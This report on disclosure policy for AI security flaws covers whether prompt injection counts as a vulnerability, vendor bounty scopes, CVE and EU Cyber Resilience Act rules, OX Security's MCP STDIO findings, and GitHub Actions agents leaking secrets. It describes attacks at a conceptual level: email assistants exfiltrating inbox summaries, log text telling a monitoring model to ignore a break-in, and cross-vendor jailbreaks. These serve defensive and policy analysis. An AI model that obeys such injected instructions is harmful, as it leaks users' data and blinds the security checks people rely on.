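Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, offered a more precise version of the claim that prompt injection is not a vulnerability. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025), he argued that injected text is usually just the means of delivering an attack. He estimated that about 95 percent of the time, the actual vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after reading the text.

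He illustrates this with an application that lets people chat with their email. An attacker sends a message containing instructions for the AI, and the user later asks for a summary of the inbox. The attacker can then get hold of the summary, perhaps including a login code, in three ways:

- The model includes an image whose web address contains the summary, as in Bargury's attack on ChatGPT. The developer can allow images only from a few trusted sites, or ask the user before loading any.
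- The model emails the summary to the attacker. The developer can require the user to approve every outgoing message.
- The model visits a web page whose address contains the summary. The developer can stop the model from making web requests, require approval for each one, or let it open only addresses that the user supplied.

The same injected text could exploit all three weaknesses, but fixing one would not fix the others. Thacker complains that bounty programme staff see "prompt injection" in several reports and reject all but one as duplicates. He advises researchers to name the actual problem, such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent", so that the vendor can see what to change.

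His argument therefore supports the vendors' view that intended behaviour is not a vulnerability, but it also makes it harder for them to reject reports. If an email assistant sends messages without approval, the vendor can't dismiss this as an inherent limit of language models, because ordinary code can add the approval step. Some of his remedies are strictly mitigations, since a distracted user may approve a message without reading it, but a vendor can make these changes and an outsider can check them.

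Microsoft's handling of EchoLeak, a multi-stage prompt injection attack, fits this account. Microsoft (2025) calls prompt injection hard to mitigate, yet the company gave EchoLeak a CVE identifier and lists it as fixed. Microsoft could stop that attack without first solving prompt injection in general.

Thacker's remaining 5 percent consists of applications where the model's judgement is the product. Suppose a company uses AI to read its security logs and raise alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs might insert text telling the model to ignore a break-in. Restricting what the model may do wouldn't help, because the attack succeeds if the model does nothing. A person could check every log entry, but then the company wouldn't need the AI. Thacker concedes that prompt injection probably counts as a vulnerability in its own right in these applications, and that developers can only reduce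 the risk and accept what is left.

The 95 percent is his impression from experience, not a count, and it may fall as companies leave more decisions to AI. An assistant that screens job applications or insurance claims can do harm simply by giving the wrong answer. As more products work like this, vendors can prevent less of the harm by tightening permissions.

In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) replied to Thacker that a weakness is still a vulnerability even if someone has to live with it. His analogy is the Pope, whose work requires him to walk among thousands of people. Being that close to a crowd makes him vulnerable, regardless of any particular attacker or weapon, and anyone assessing the risk to him would count it even if the visit goes ahead.

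Miessler also draws a comparison with SQL injection, which the security industry classifies as a vulnerability and not merely as a means of delivery. Language models confuse data with commands in the same way. The comparison works for classification even though, as Miessler acknowledges, only SQL injection has a reliable remedy. If anything, the lack of a remedy for the weakness in language models makes it odder to deny that the weakness exists.

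He also worries that people who see the confusion as simply how language models work will stop looking for alternatives. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate. Research on separating instructions from data has continued while vendors have kept prompt injection out of their bounty programmes, so what the problem is called may matter less than he thinks.

The two hardly disagree about bug bounties. Miessler accepts that a report to a bounty programme should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because these programmes are meant for specific, acute problems. He wants the engineers responsible for the whole system to keep the general weakness on their list of risks. A vendor can do both, and it can reject a bounty report without denying that a vulnerability exists.

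### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how widely vendors hold these views. They drew their sample from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories, which yielded 264 companies after removing duplicates. For each company, they looked for a way to report vulnerabilities, checking its website, the main bounty platforms, web searches and the standard file in which websites publish security contacts.

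They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36 percent. About 40 percent ran a bounty programme and 16 percent accepted reports without paying for them. The rest gave only an email address or similar contact. Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI vulnerabilities or AI products in their policies. Among companies that make models, 48 percent did.

The researchers divided the AI-related parts of those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.816). The researchers also counted how often the policies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope.

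| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

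These percentages are shares of the policies that mention each flaw, and few policies mention either one. The 71 percent for prompt injection is 10 of 14 policies, so fewer than 4 percent of the 264 companies expressly accepted such reports. The 27 percent for jailbreaking is 3 of 11.

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws described by the security rule they break, such as one customer reading another's data. They were less willing to accept attacks on the model, and least willing to accept problems with what the model says. They don't seem to have excluded flaws mainly because they couldn't fix them. Four of the five policies that mentioned adversarial examples put them in scope, although no known method removes those either.

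Eight vendors said they excluded problems because these had no demonstrated impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, five because the problems weren't reproducible and four because the risk was low. Only two said that patching wasn't possible, so that defence is less common than its prominence in the debate suggests, at least in published policies.

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles. The 46 proactive companies (17 percent) told researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encouraged reports. Another 29 added AI products or flaws to their existing lists without much explanation, and eight sent AI reports to a separate channel that paid nothing. The largest group, the 115 silent companies (44 percent), had not changed their policies to address AI. The remaining 103 (39 percent) were restrictive, but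 96 of them had no reporting channel at all, and only seven had a channel and expressly refused AI reports. One of those seven, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary.

So outright refusal was rare, and a researcher was far more likely to find no rule. The lack of a rule didn't always mean that a company would reject a report. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, didn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, yet it had patched a flaw that let injected text run arbitrary code on a user's machine.

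A study of policies can't show how many valid reports vendors turn away, how quickly they respond, or whether a narrow scope saves them work. The researchers couldn't see private programmes or internal testing, and they may have missed some contact addresses. Gartner's lists also leave out many smaller companies that build products on rented models. Some of the historical data looks doubtful. The study dates a prompt injection policy at the software company Asana to 2020, two years before the attack got that name.

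The picture is also slightly out of date, because the researchers' record of policy changes ends in August 2025. They listed OpenAI among the companies with a separate channel that doesn't pay for reports, but OpenAI now pays for some prompt injection reports.

### What the CVE rules count as a vulnerability

A bounty policy determines which reports a vendor will pay for. The rules for CVE identifiers are a better test of whether intended behaviour can be a vulnerability, because they apply across the industry and aren't about money. The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. It uses "MUST" for obligations, "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MAY" for choices left to the CNA, the organisation that assigns the identifier.

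The definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second closely matches CERT/CC's broad definition, which depends on whether someone can break a security policy. Neither part depends on what the designer intended. An assistant that forwards private mail to a stranger harms confidentiality even if every component works as designed.

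The definition excludes much of what vendors want to exclude. Clause 4.1.2 recommends against counting behaviour with no security impact as a vulnerability, which covers a chatbot that a user has prompted to be rude. Jailbreaks that produce dangerous instructions are harder to classify. They defeat a safeguard, but the likely victims are third parties, and the product's confidentiality, integrity and availability may be unaffected.

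Vendors get their best support from clause 4.1.6, which the CVE Program reworded in this version. The clause recommends against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability. A filter that catches most injected prompts is one such technique, so a reworded prompt that gets through shouldn't receive its own identifier. The clause makes exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific vulnerabilities in a technique's implementation. A filter that skipped all attachments because of a coding error would fall under the second exception.

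But 4.1.6 covers only the bypass. If a prompt gets past the filter and the assistant then sends out private mail without asking, the missing approval step is a separate weakness, and the vendor can't use the filter's imperfection to dismiss it. The rules also recommend separate identifiers for vulnerabilities that a vendor can fix independently. This supports Thacker's complaint about duplicates, since each of his three email bugs has its own fix.

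Clause 4.1.13 allows a CNA to recognise a new vulnerability in something once considered acceptable if circumstances have changed. One of its examples is the identifier for MD5, the fingerprinting algorithm that became unsafe as attacks on it improved and computers got faster. Another concerns a product that sent data unencrypted, which was normal practice until attitudes changed. Neither design had to change to count as a vulnerability. The same reasoning could apply to a language model that follows any instruction it reads. This behaviour is fairly harmless while the model only answers its user's questions, but much less so once a vendor connects it to a mailbox full of messages from strangers.

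Clause 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and it lists artificial intelligence as an example. AI products are therefore not exempt as a special case. Clause 4.2.7 recommends that CNAs assign identifiers "whether or not a Fix is available", so a vendor cannot argue that a behaviour falls outside the system because nobody knows how to remove it. The vendor can still argue that the behaviour has no security impact.

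Under clause 4.1.3, a CNA may decide that a default setting is not a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known. The same clause recommends treating a default as a vulnerability if it leads to surprising security behaviour or lets an attacker exploit the product directly. An assistant that can send mail without approval by default could meet both criteria for a vulnerability, so documenting that setting might not be enough to support the vendor's case.

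A vendor that is its own CNA still makes the first decision on whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw has been publicly disclosed and the vendor refuses an identifier or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide. If the flaw is still private, a researcher who is told that no vulnerability exists has to open a dispute. The rules therefore make it easier to challenge "working as intended" after publication than during an embargo, which gives a frustrated researcher another reason to publish.

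The CVE Program's rules are about identifying flaws. The program doesn't require any particular disclosure policy, so assigning an identifier doesn't oblige anyone to observe an embargo or produce a fix.

### Two HTTP/2 flaws and clause 4.2.14

Clause 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on the functionality or specification of another product. If there is a secure way to use that functionality or specification, the CNA must assign a separate identifier to each known vulnerable implementation. If there is no secure way, the CNA must assign one identifier that covers the flaw everywhere it appears. If the CNA is unsure, it should assign separate identifiers.

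Two flaws in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to request pages from web servers, illustrate the difference. HTTP/2 lets a browser send many requests over one connection, each in its own stream. The server limits how many streams can be open at once, often to about 100, and the browser can cancel a request at any time.

In the attack called Rapid Reset, a client opens a stream and cancels it immediately. The cancelled stream no longer counts towards the limit, so the client can open another straight away, even though the server has already started work on the first request. By repeating this, an attacker can send far more requests than the limit is meant to allow. Attackers were doing this by August 2023, when Google recorded a peak of 398 million requests per second. Google, Cloudflare and Amazon disclosed the flaw that October under a single identifier, CVE-2023-44487, which vendors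 of many web servers then used in their own advisories.

In April 2024, the researcher Bartek Nowotarski disclosed CONTINUATION Flood, an attack that exploits the way HTTP/2 sends headers, the information that accompanies a request. A client can split long headers into several pieces and mark the last one. An attacker keeps sending pieces and never marks the end. Some servers kept storing or decoding them until they ran out of memory or processing power. But a server could limit how much it accepted and still follow the protocol, and some already did. The flaw therefore received separate identifiers for Node.js, Go, the Apache web server and other affected software.

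The cases are harder to separate than the clause implies. Vendors dealt with Rapid Reset by counting cancellations and closing abusive connections, without replacing HTTP/2. The developers of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, said its way of counting streams already protected it. This suggests that the protocol could be used securely, so a CNA could have argued for separate identifiers. Both decisions predate the current rules, so they illustrate the clause but did not apply it.

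The clause is a problem for an AI vendor that calls prompt injection inherent. The maker of the email assistant rents its language model from another company. If the maker could have used the model safely, for example by requiring approval before the assistant sends mail, the assistant has its own vulnerability and should get its own identifier. If there is no safe way to use the model for this purpose, the clause calls for one shared identifier. Once a CNA accepts that the weakness meets the definition of a vulnerability, calling it inherent affects how many identifiers it should get, but it should still get at least one.

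It is less clear what a shared identifier would cover. Every CVE record must name at least one affected product, and "language models" is a class of technology, not a product. A record can point to the published specification for HTTP/2, but competing models have no common specification and share only a general way of processing text. A record for one company's model would be easier to write, but it would not cover the same weakness in competitors' models.

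### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

European law doesn't exempt design flaws either. The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The word "susceptibility" describes a language model's response to hidden instructions fairly well. As in the CVE rules, the definition doesn't depend on the designer's intentions or on whether a patch exists.

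The Act's reporting duties are narrower than this definition. They cover only actively exploited vulnerabilities, where there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. A researcher's test on her own account wouldn't trigger them. A manufacturer that learns of active exploitation must send a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, but the first two deadlines apply even if there is never a fix.

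Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply from 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. Most of the other obligations apply from 11 December 2027, including the requirement that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read strictly, this requirement could rule out every assistant built on a current language model. But the Act ties it to the manufacturer's risk assessment, so a product may still comply if the manufacturer has reduced its remaining weaknesses to an acceptable level.

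Two other limits matter more for AI products. The Act covers hardware, software, and remote processing that the product needs to work and for which the manufacturer is responsible. An installed AI browser would normally qualify, but a chatbot that people use only through a website may not. The definition also doesn't settle what counts as one vulnerability. If each successful prompt counts as a new vulnerability, a manufacturer might have to file reports every day, but if the vulnerability is the assistant's general susceptibility, the manufacturer might report it once and treat later prompts as further evidence of it.

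A manufacturer that learns of active exploitation must also inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk. It can't wait until it has a fix, and it is not exempt if the product is working as intended.

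## The case for notifying vendors and users anyway

A vendor that calls a behaviour intended has decided what it will do about a report. That decision doesn't bind the other companies that have built on the same design, and their customers may never hear of it. People who favour notice for design flaws want those companies and customers to know about the flaw even if the designer will change nothing. They rely on four claims:

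- The vendor may not know what its design allows, or may not know that its protections fail.
- Other companies that built on the design can change their own products without waiting for its author.
- Users can switch off a feature, isolate a product or decline to buy it, but only if somebody tells them why they should.
- With a dated report, outsiders can see what a vendor knew and what it chose to do.

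The first two claims support reporting flaws privately to vendors, and the other two support publishing them. OX Security reported a flaw in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to dozens of vendors over about five months, and that case is relevant to all four claims.

### How a configuration value starts a program

MCP connects an AI application, called the client, to a server, a program that gives the AI a tool or a source of data. The server can run on a remote machine or on the same computer as the client. For local servers, MCP has a transport called STDIO, named after standard input and output, the channels local programs use to exchange text. The client starts the server itself and then sends it messages through these channels.

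The client reads a configuration value that names the program to start and its options. Most developers leave this step to MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), libraries of ready-made code. As OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains, the SDKs run whatever program the value names. If the program isn't an MCP server, the SDK returns an error only after the program has run.

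This is fairly safe if a developer writes the value and nobody else can change it. The security company Penligent points out that developer tools have started other programs this way for decades. It becomes dangerous when an application lets someone else supply the value, as when a web application has a settings page where users add their own MCP servers. If the application passes their entries to the SDK unchecked, any user can choose what runs on the company's machine and may be able to take the data and keys stored there. Some coding assistants can edit their own configuration file, so a prompt injection can have the same effect on a developer's computer.

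### OX Security's reports

OX Security, a software security company, first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source AI research tool. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's researchers initially blamed a component from LangChain, whose software GPT Researcher used, and then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code. Between November 2025 and April 2026, they made more than 30 reports to vendors and maintainers.

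Some of the vendors probably didn't know they were exposed. Letta, a platform for building AI agents, offered only network connections on its settings page, but its servers accepted STDIO configurations that a user sent by other means. OX Security ran commands on Letta's live servers this way, and Letta then patched its official site. Flowise, which makes another tool for building agents, knew about the risk and allowed only certain commands. OX got around this restriction in a single step, so even Flowise could learn from a report.

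OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists ten affected products and the status of each at publication. The table below corrects one of its identifiers.

| Product | CVE identifier | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported |
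| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched |

OX's original table mistakenly gives Jaaz the same CVE number as Bisheng. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* gives Jaaz its own number, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirms it. Anyone who looked up the wrong number would have learned little, because in June Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46955* (2026), an entry for Bisheng's number, still had no defined product or severity rating.

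Three vendors had patched their products, one had added a warning, and six had only received a report. Of the three patched products, OX Security's advisory names a fixed release only for LiteLLM. DocsGPT had repaired its own website, but the latest version that people could download and run themselves was still listed as affected, as was every version of Bisheng.

OX's estimates of scale are much less reliable than its individual findings. It reports more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Downloads can overstate installations, because one team's automated systems may fetch the same library many times, and an installation is at risk only if someone untrusted can influence the configuration value. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, a summary of the same research, gives the figure as "50M+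 downloads" under its headline and has "200K+" servers instead of "up to" 200,000. OX also sells a product that detects this flaw, so it benefits if the problem looks large. It rates the flaw in Jaaz as critical, whereas INCIBE lists a score of 7.3 out of 10, which counts as high.

The evidence that the flaw was serious is better for particular products. OX ran commands on six platforms with real users. It also found more than 915 publicly accessible installations of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, where an attacker didn't need an account.

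OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January 2026 and, after repeated attempts to reach the maintainers, got its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March. Its advisory lists every version as affected and gives no CVE identifier, so anyone running LangFlow who waited for an update or a scanner alert might have heard nothing about the flaw. Those who read OX's advice could take the service off the public internet, run it in a sandbox, or disable it without help from Anthropic or LangFlow's maintainers.

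### Why Anthropic called the behaviour expected

Anthropic told OX that it did not "consider this a valid security vulnerability", because the user has to give explicit permission for the file change. According to OX Security, Anthropic also described STDIO's way of running programs as a secure default and said that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to it. LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour expected. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, summarises their main argument as one of flexibility, that a universal standard shouldn't put strict limits on what developers can do.

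The point about permission is strongest for coding assistants that ask before they edit a file. OX found the problem in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but exploiting it in any of them required at least one action from the user. Exploiting it in Windsurf required none, and Windsurf was the only one of the group to receive an identifier from this research. Permission means less if users can't tell what they are approving, which OX says could happen. The point doesn't apply to a web application like LangFlow, where a stranger can fill in the settings page without the owner approving anything.

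For web applications, Anthropic has to rely on its argument that developers are responsible, which is stronger than OX allows. OX suggested that developers list the permitted commands in advance, or set a flag with an alarming name before the SDK would run arbitrary ones. It claimed that changing the official SDKs would instantly protect every downstream project, but each project would first have to adopt the new version, and a developer who wanted users to add their own servers could set the flag. Lists of permitted commands can also fail. OX got past the ones in Flowise and Upsonic because some permitted commands can start others. Still, the flag would have warned developers of the danger while they were writing the code.

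ITPro reports that Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with MCP adapters, especially those that use STDIO, while leaving developers responsible for securing their code. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now states that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox" and makes whoever deploys a server with reduced privileges responsible for isolating it. The policy still accepts reports of protocol-level vulnerabilities, so it doesn't exclude design flaws in general. When maintainers receive a report about one SDK, they check whether others have the same problem so that fixes and advisories can be released together.

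The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has also acknowledged gaps in the protocol. Its proposal *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server* states that the specification did not address "one-click" installation, in which a client can run a command that the user never sees. According to Cantina's *MCP stdio code execution risk*, the project's security guidance treats setting up a local server as a code-execution risk that calls for consent, transparency and sandboxing. The MCP security group also plans to work on isolating STDIO processes.

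The designers of MCP understood the general risk, and reporting it to them again led mainly to better documentation. But if downstream developers are responsible for handling that risk, as Anthropic holds, they need to be told about it. OX argued that nobody can expect tens of thousands of developers, most of whom aren't security engineers, to discover it on their own. Thirty private reports reach only a small fraction of these developers, and OX could reach the rest only by publishing. OX told Anthropic that it planned to publish, and Anthropic didn't object.

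MCP also no longer belongs to Anthropic alone. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* notes that the company donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, a few weeks after OX began its research, and that OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it. Changing the design would now affect many companies, but each can restrict its own use of STDIO without the others' agreement.

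### What ten separate identifiers imply

Each of the ten products has its own CVE identifier. Under clause 4.2.14 of the CVE rules, this suggests that a secure way to use MCP exists. This is weak evidence, because a CNA also assigns separate identifiers when it is unsure, and the current version of the rules came later. LiteLLM's patch is better evidence, because it fixed the product without changing the protocol.

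If there is a secure way to use MCP, OX is wrong to suggest that the danger will remain until the protocol changes, and MCP's design flaw is not inherent. But a vendor whose product passes strangers' input to STDIO can't excuse this by saying that the protocol works that way, because the vendor could have used it differently.

OX names 13 projects whose maintainers rejected its reports as expected behaviour, including some from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Some maintainers answered that their product is meant to let users run code. Others said that they supply only the connection and that developers who use it must secure their own applications. Still others said that the code runs in a sandbox, where it can't reach other users' data. OX accepts this last point but notes that an attacker could still steal computing power. A sandboxed product may well have no vulnerability worth an identifier.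 The makers of connecting software, however, are in much the same position as Anthropic and have their own downstream developers to warn.

Other researchers had already reported the same underlying problem in at least five products, including Cursor and the chat application LibreChat. They reported each case separately, so a vendor could fix its own product without learning that others had the same weakness. OX's main contribution was connecting these cases. A researcher who sees a common cause can warn companies that no single vendor would think to contact.

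### MCP flaws by November 2026

More reports of flaws in MCP software followed OX's publication. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) described 253 verified vulnerabilities across 118 MCP servers. A week earlier, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city had each fixed the same flaw in their own MCP servers. The flaw, server-side request forgery, lets an attacker use a server to send requests to systems the attacker can't reach directly. It differs from the STDIO problem but supports the same argument about downstream vendors, because each of the five organisations could repair its own server.

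Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. As of late November, vendors had released fixes for the five flaws that the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. This doesn't show that publicity produced the fixes, since security firms often wait for a fix before they publish. The firm's co-founder Noa Hen said that the flaws lay mainly in how developers had implemented MCP, not in the protocol itself. If that is right, most of the people who can fix them are downstream developers.

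The STDIO problem also persists. TridentStack's *CVE-2026-54449* describes it in LangBot, a chatbot platform, where anyone who can get an account can run commands on the server. No fixed version was available when TridentStack reviewed the flaw.

### Three AI agents on GitHub Actions

In the MCP case, OX publicly disclosed an issue that several vendors would not treat as a vulnerability. In another case from 2026, the vendors accepted the reports and paid for them but told their users very little.

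GitHub Actions runs automated jobs on software projects hosted on GitHub. Companies have built AI agents for it that review proposed changes or work on reported problems. These agents have to read text that outsiders write, and they often run in an environment that contains the project's secret keys. The security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, found that an outsider's text could make three such agents reveal those keys: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

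Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. It rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid him $100 in November, and blocked the one command his attack had used. Google paid $1,337. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Google also added protective instructions to the text that guides its agent. Guan considered both changes partial. Google's agent still had the same tools. He thought his attack on Anthropic's agent would in principle work again with a different command, although he had not attempted a full bypass.

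Guan's account of GitHub's response to his report appears in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from GitHub's own code that the company had built a filter to stop this kind of leak. GitHub then reopened the report, paid him $500 in March 2026, and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". It had known about the general weakness, but apparently not that an attacker could get past all three of the extra protections it had added. The exchange also put GitHub's position on record, including that it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure further.

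The Next Web reported that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier. The only public warning was in Anthropic's documentation for *Claude Code Security Review*, which now says that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. It recommends a setting that requires a maintainer to approve any job that an outside contributor triggers.

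This is good advice, but it mostly reaches people setting up the tool for the first time. Someone who installed it earlier has little reason to reread the page. The page's sample configuration always runs the latest version, so a project that copied it would have had the command blocked without its maintainers learning of the warning. Maintainers who had chosen to stay on an older version would have received neither the block nor the warning.

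Guan published in April 2026, about six months after Anthropic received his report. During that time, project owners could have limited the agents to trusted contributors, removed tools that the agents didn't need, and replaced any keys that might have leaked. Many projects were probably never exposed, since GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs triggered when an outsider proposes a change from a separate copy of the project. An advisory could have listed the settings that put projects at risk. The vendors could also have assigned identifiers without first solving prompt injection, as GitHub's owner, Microsoft, had done for EchoLeak.

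Guan's pattern was not especially hard to find. Microsoft reported that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, a related tool, could also expose a project's secrets when it processed untrusted material.

### Jailbreaks shared by several vendors

CERT/CC has also tried notifying several vendors about weaknesses in the models themselves. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025, VU#667211) describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on competing chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. CERT/CC took this as a sign of a systemic weakness. It considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought their reach across so many services increased the risk.

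This note concerned specific inputs that vendors could act on, unlike CERT/CC's generic note on adversarial examples. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published the note on 25 April. Most vendors had 50 days' notice, but X had only 17.

DeepSeek was the only one of the seven with a statement in the published note. It concluded that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" its model appeared to reveal were hallucinations and that no real information had leaked. It therefore classed the report as a "traditional jailbreak attack", not "an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

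DeepSeek's distinction is useful for deciding who should handle a report. A leak of real internal data might call for changes to the system around the model, whereas a jailbreak is a matter for the people who train the model and its filters. But DeepSeek was judging only its own product. CERT/CC called the weakness systemic because nearly identical wording also worked on competitors' products, and DeepSeek didn't explain why it did. A coordinator that hears from several vendors can more easily notice such a pattern than any one of them.

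It is hard to tell how much the notice achieved. CERT/CC writes that various vendors provided statements and altered their services, but every vendor entry except DeepSeek's lacks a statement and lists the vendor's status as unknown. The result was clearer for an earlier CERT/CC note by Cullen, which concerned a jailbreak of ChatGPT alone. OpenAI responded and mitigated the problem.

VU#667211 supports notifying vendors more than it supports notifying the public, because it gives ordinary users nothing to switch off or avoid. Companies that offer a chatbot to their own customers might benefit from knowing that its refusals are unreliable, but they don't need to know how the jailbreaks work.

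### Warning fatigue and help for attackers

Critics of notices without a remedy worry that readers who receive many warnings and can't install a fix for any of them may stop paying attention to all warnings, including those that do come with a fix. They also worry that attackers may read every notice.

Hen gave some support to the worry about fatigue when she told Matthews that businesses get so many signals about vulnerabilities that "they can't fix it all". A warning may also achieve little. Upsonic responded to OX by adding a notice that STDIO servers can run commands directly on the machine, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-30625*. Users who want to connect a tool may well dismiss the notice and carry on.

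However, a notice without a fix can still be useful if it tells readers what else to do. TridentStack found no published remedy for LangBot, but the attack requires an account, so an owner can stop strangers from registering. That advice takes a minute to follow. Vendors and coordinators can also reduce the number of notices by describing a shared cause once, as Peterson proposed for industrial controllers. OX's advisory similarly sorts its findings into four groups under one cause. Fatigue also doesn't justify silence in the GitHub Actions case, because one advisory from each vendor would have been enough.

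The worry about attackers is harder to answer. OX named products that had no fix, identified the files responsible in several of them, and posted videos of some of its attacks. Leaving out the videos would have helped only a little, because the flaw is so simple that a skilled attacker can get most of what they need from the product's name and the relevant setting. Owners need the same two facts to switch the feature off. OX seems to have recognised the danger, since it withheld the names of three affected products from its advisory, but it named the six products in its table whose vendors had only received a report.

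This worry is an argument against publishing, but hardly against private reports. OX's messages to LiteLLM, Letta and the others could help attackers only if a recipient leaked them, and they led some of those vendors to fix their products or live services. So even someone who thinks OX should never have publicly named unpatched products has reason to want the vendors told.

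## What advance notice has achieved for design flaws

OX Security's private reports led several vendors to change their products, even though MCP's design changed little. MCP may be an easy case, because developers could already use it safely. Other design flaws have affected most of the internet, nearly every modern processor and most programming languages, and nobody could have replaced those designs during an embargo. The best evidence on whether advance notice is worth giving is what the people who received it did in those cases.

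### DNS cache poisoning in 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. Internet providers run servers called resolvers, which look up names for their customers and cache each answer for a while. A resolver queries the server responsible for the name and accepts the first reply that seems to match. In 2008, the match depended mainly on a random 16-bit query number. If an attacker's forged reply had the right number and arrived before the real one, everyone who used that resolver could end up on a fake website.

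A 16-bit number has 2^16 = 65,536 possible values. An attacker who gets k forged replies in before the real one, each with a different number, succeeds with probability k/65,536. For k = 100, this is about 0.15 percent. Specialists had known about the weakness for years but mostly tolerated it because a failed attempt left the correct answer in the cache, and the attacker then had to wait, often for hours, for it to expire before trying again.

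Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker asks the resolver for a name that doesn't exist, such as 1.example.com. If the forgery fails, the attacker asks for 2.example.com, and so on. None of these names is in the cache, so every question starts a new race. The forged reply also gives a false address for the server that handles all of example.com, so a single win is enough to take over the whole domain. After r races, the attacker's chance of having won at least one is

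1 − (1 − k/65,536)^r

With 100 forgeries per race, this passes 50 percent after about 454 races. At ten races a second, that takes 45 seconds.

A resolver that followed the standard exactly was vulnerable. The thorough remedy was DNSSEC, an extension that signs DNS records cryptographically, but domain owners and resolver operators worldwide would have had to adopt it. Kaminsky told a small group privately, and on 31 March 2008, sixteen engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters to choose a quicker fix. They decided to have resolvers send each question from a randomly chosen port, another 16-bit number that a reply has to match. About 64,500 ports are usable, so the attacker now had to guess among roughly 4.2 billion combinations. At the same rate of attack, the average time to success rose from about a minute to 49 days.

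Microsoft, Cisco, the maintainers of the widely used DNS program BIND and other vendors released their updates together on 8 July. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had built the same defence, random ports, into his own DNS software years earlier, but most other vendors had not followed him. Kaminsky's notice gave them a reason to act and a common release date.

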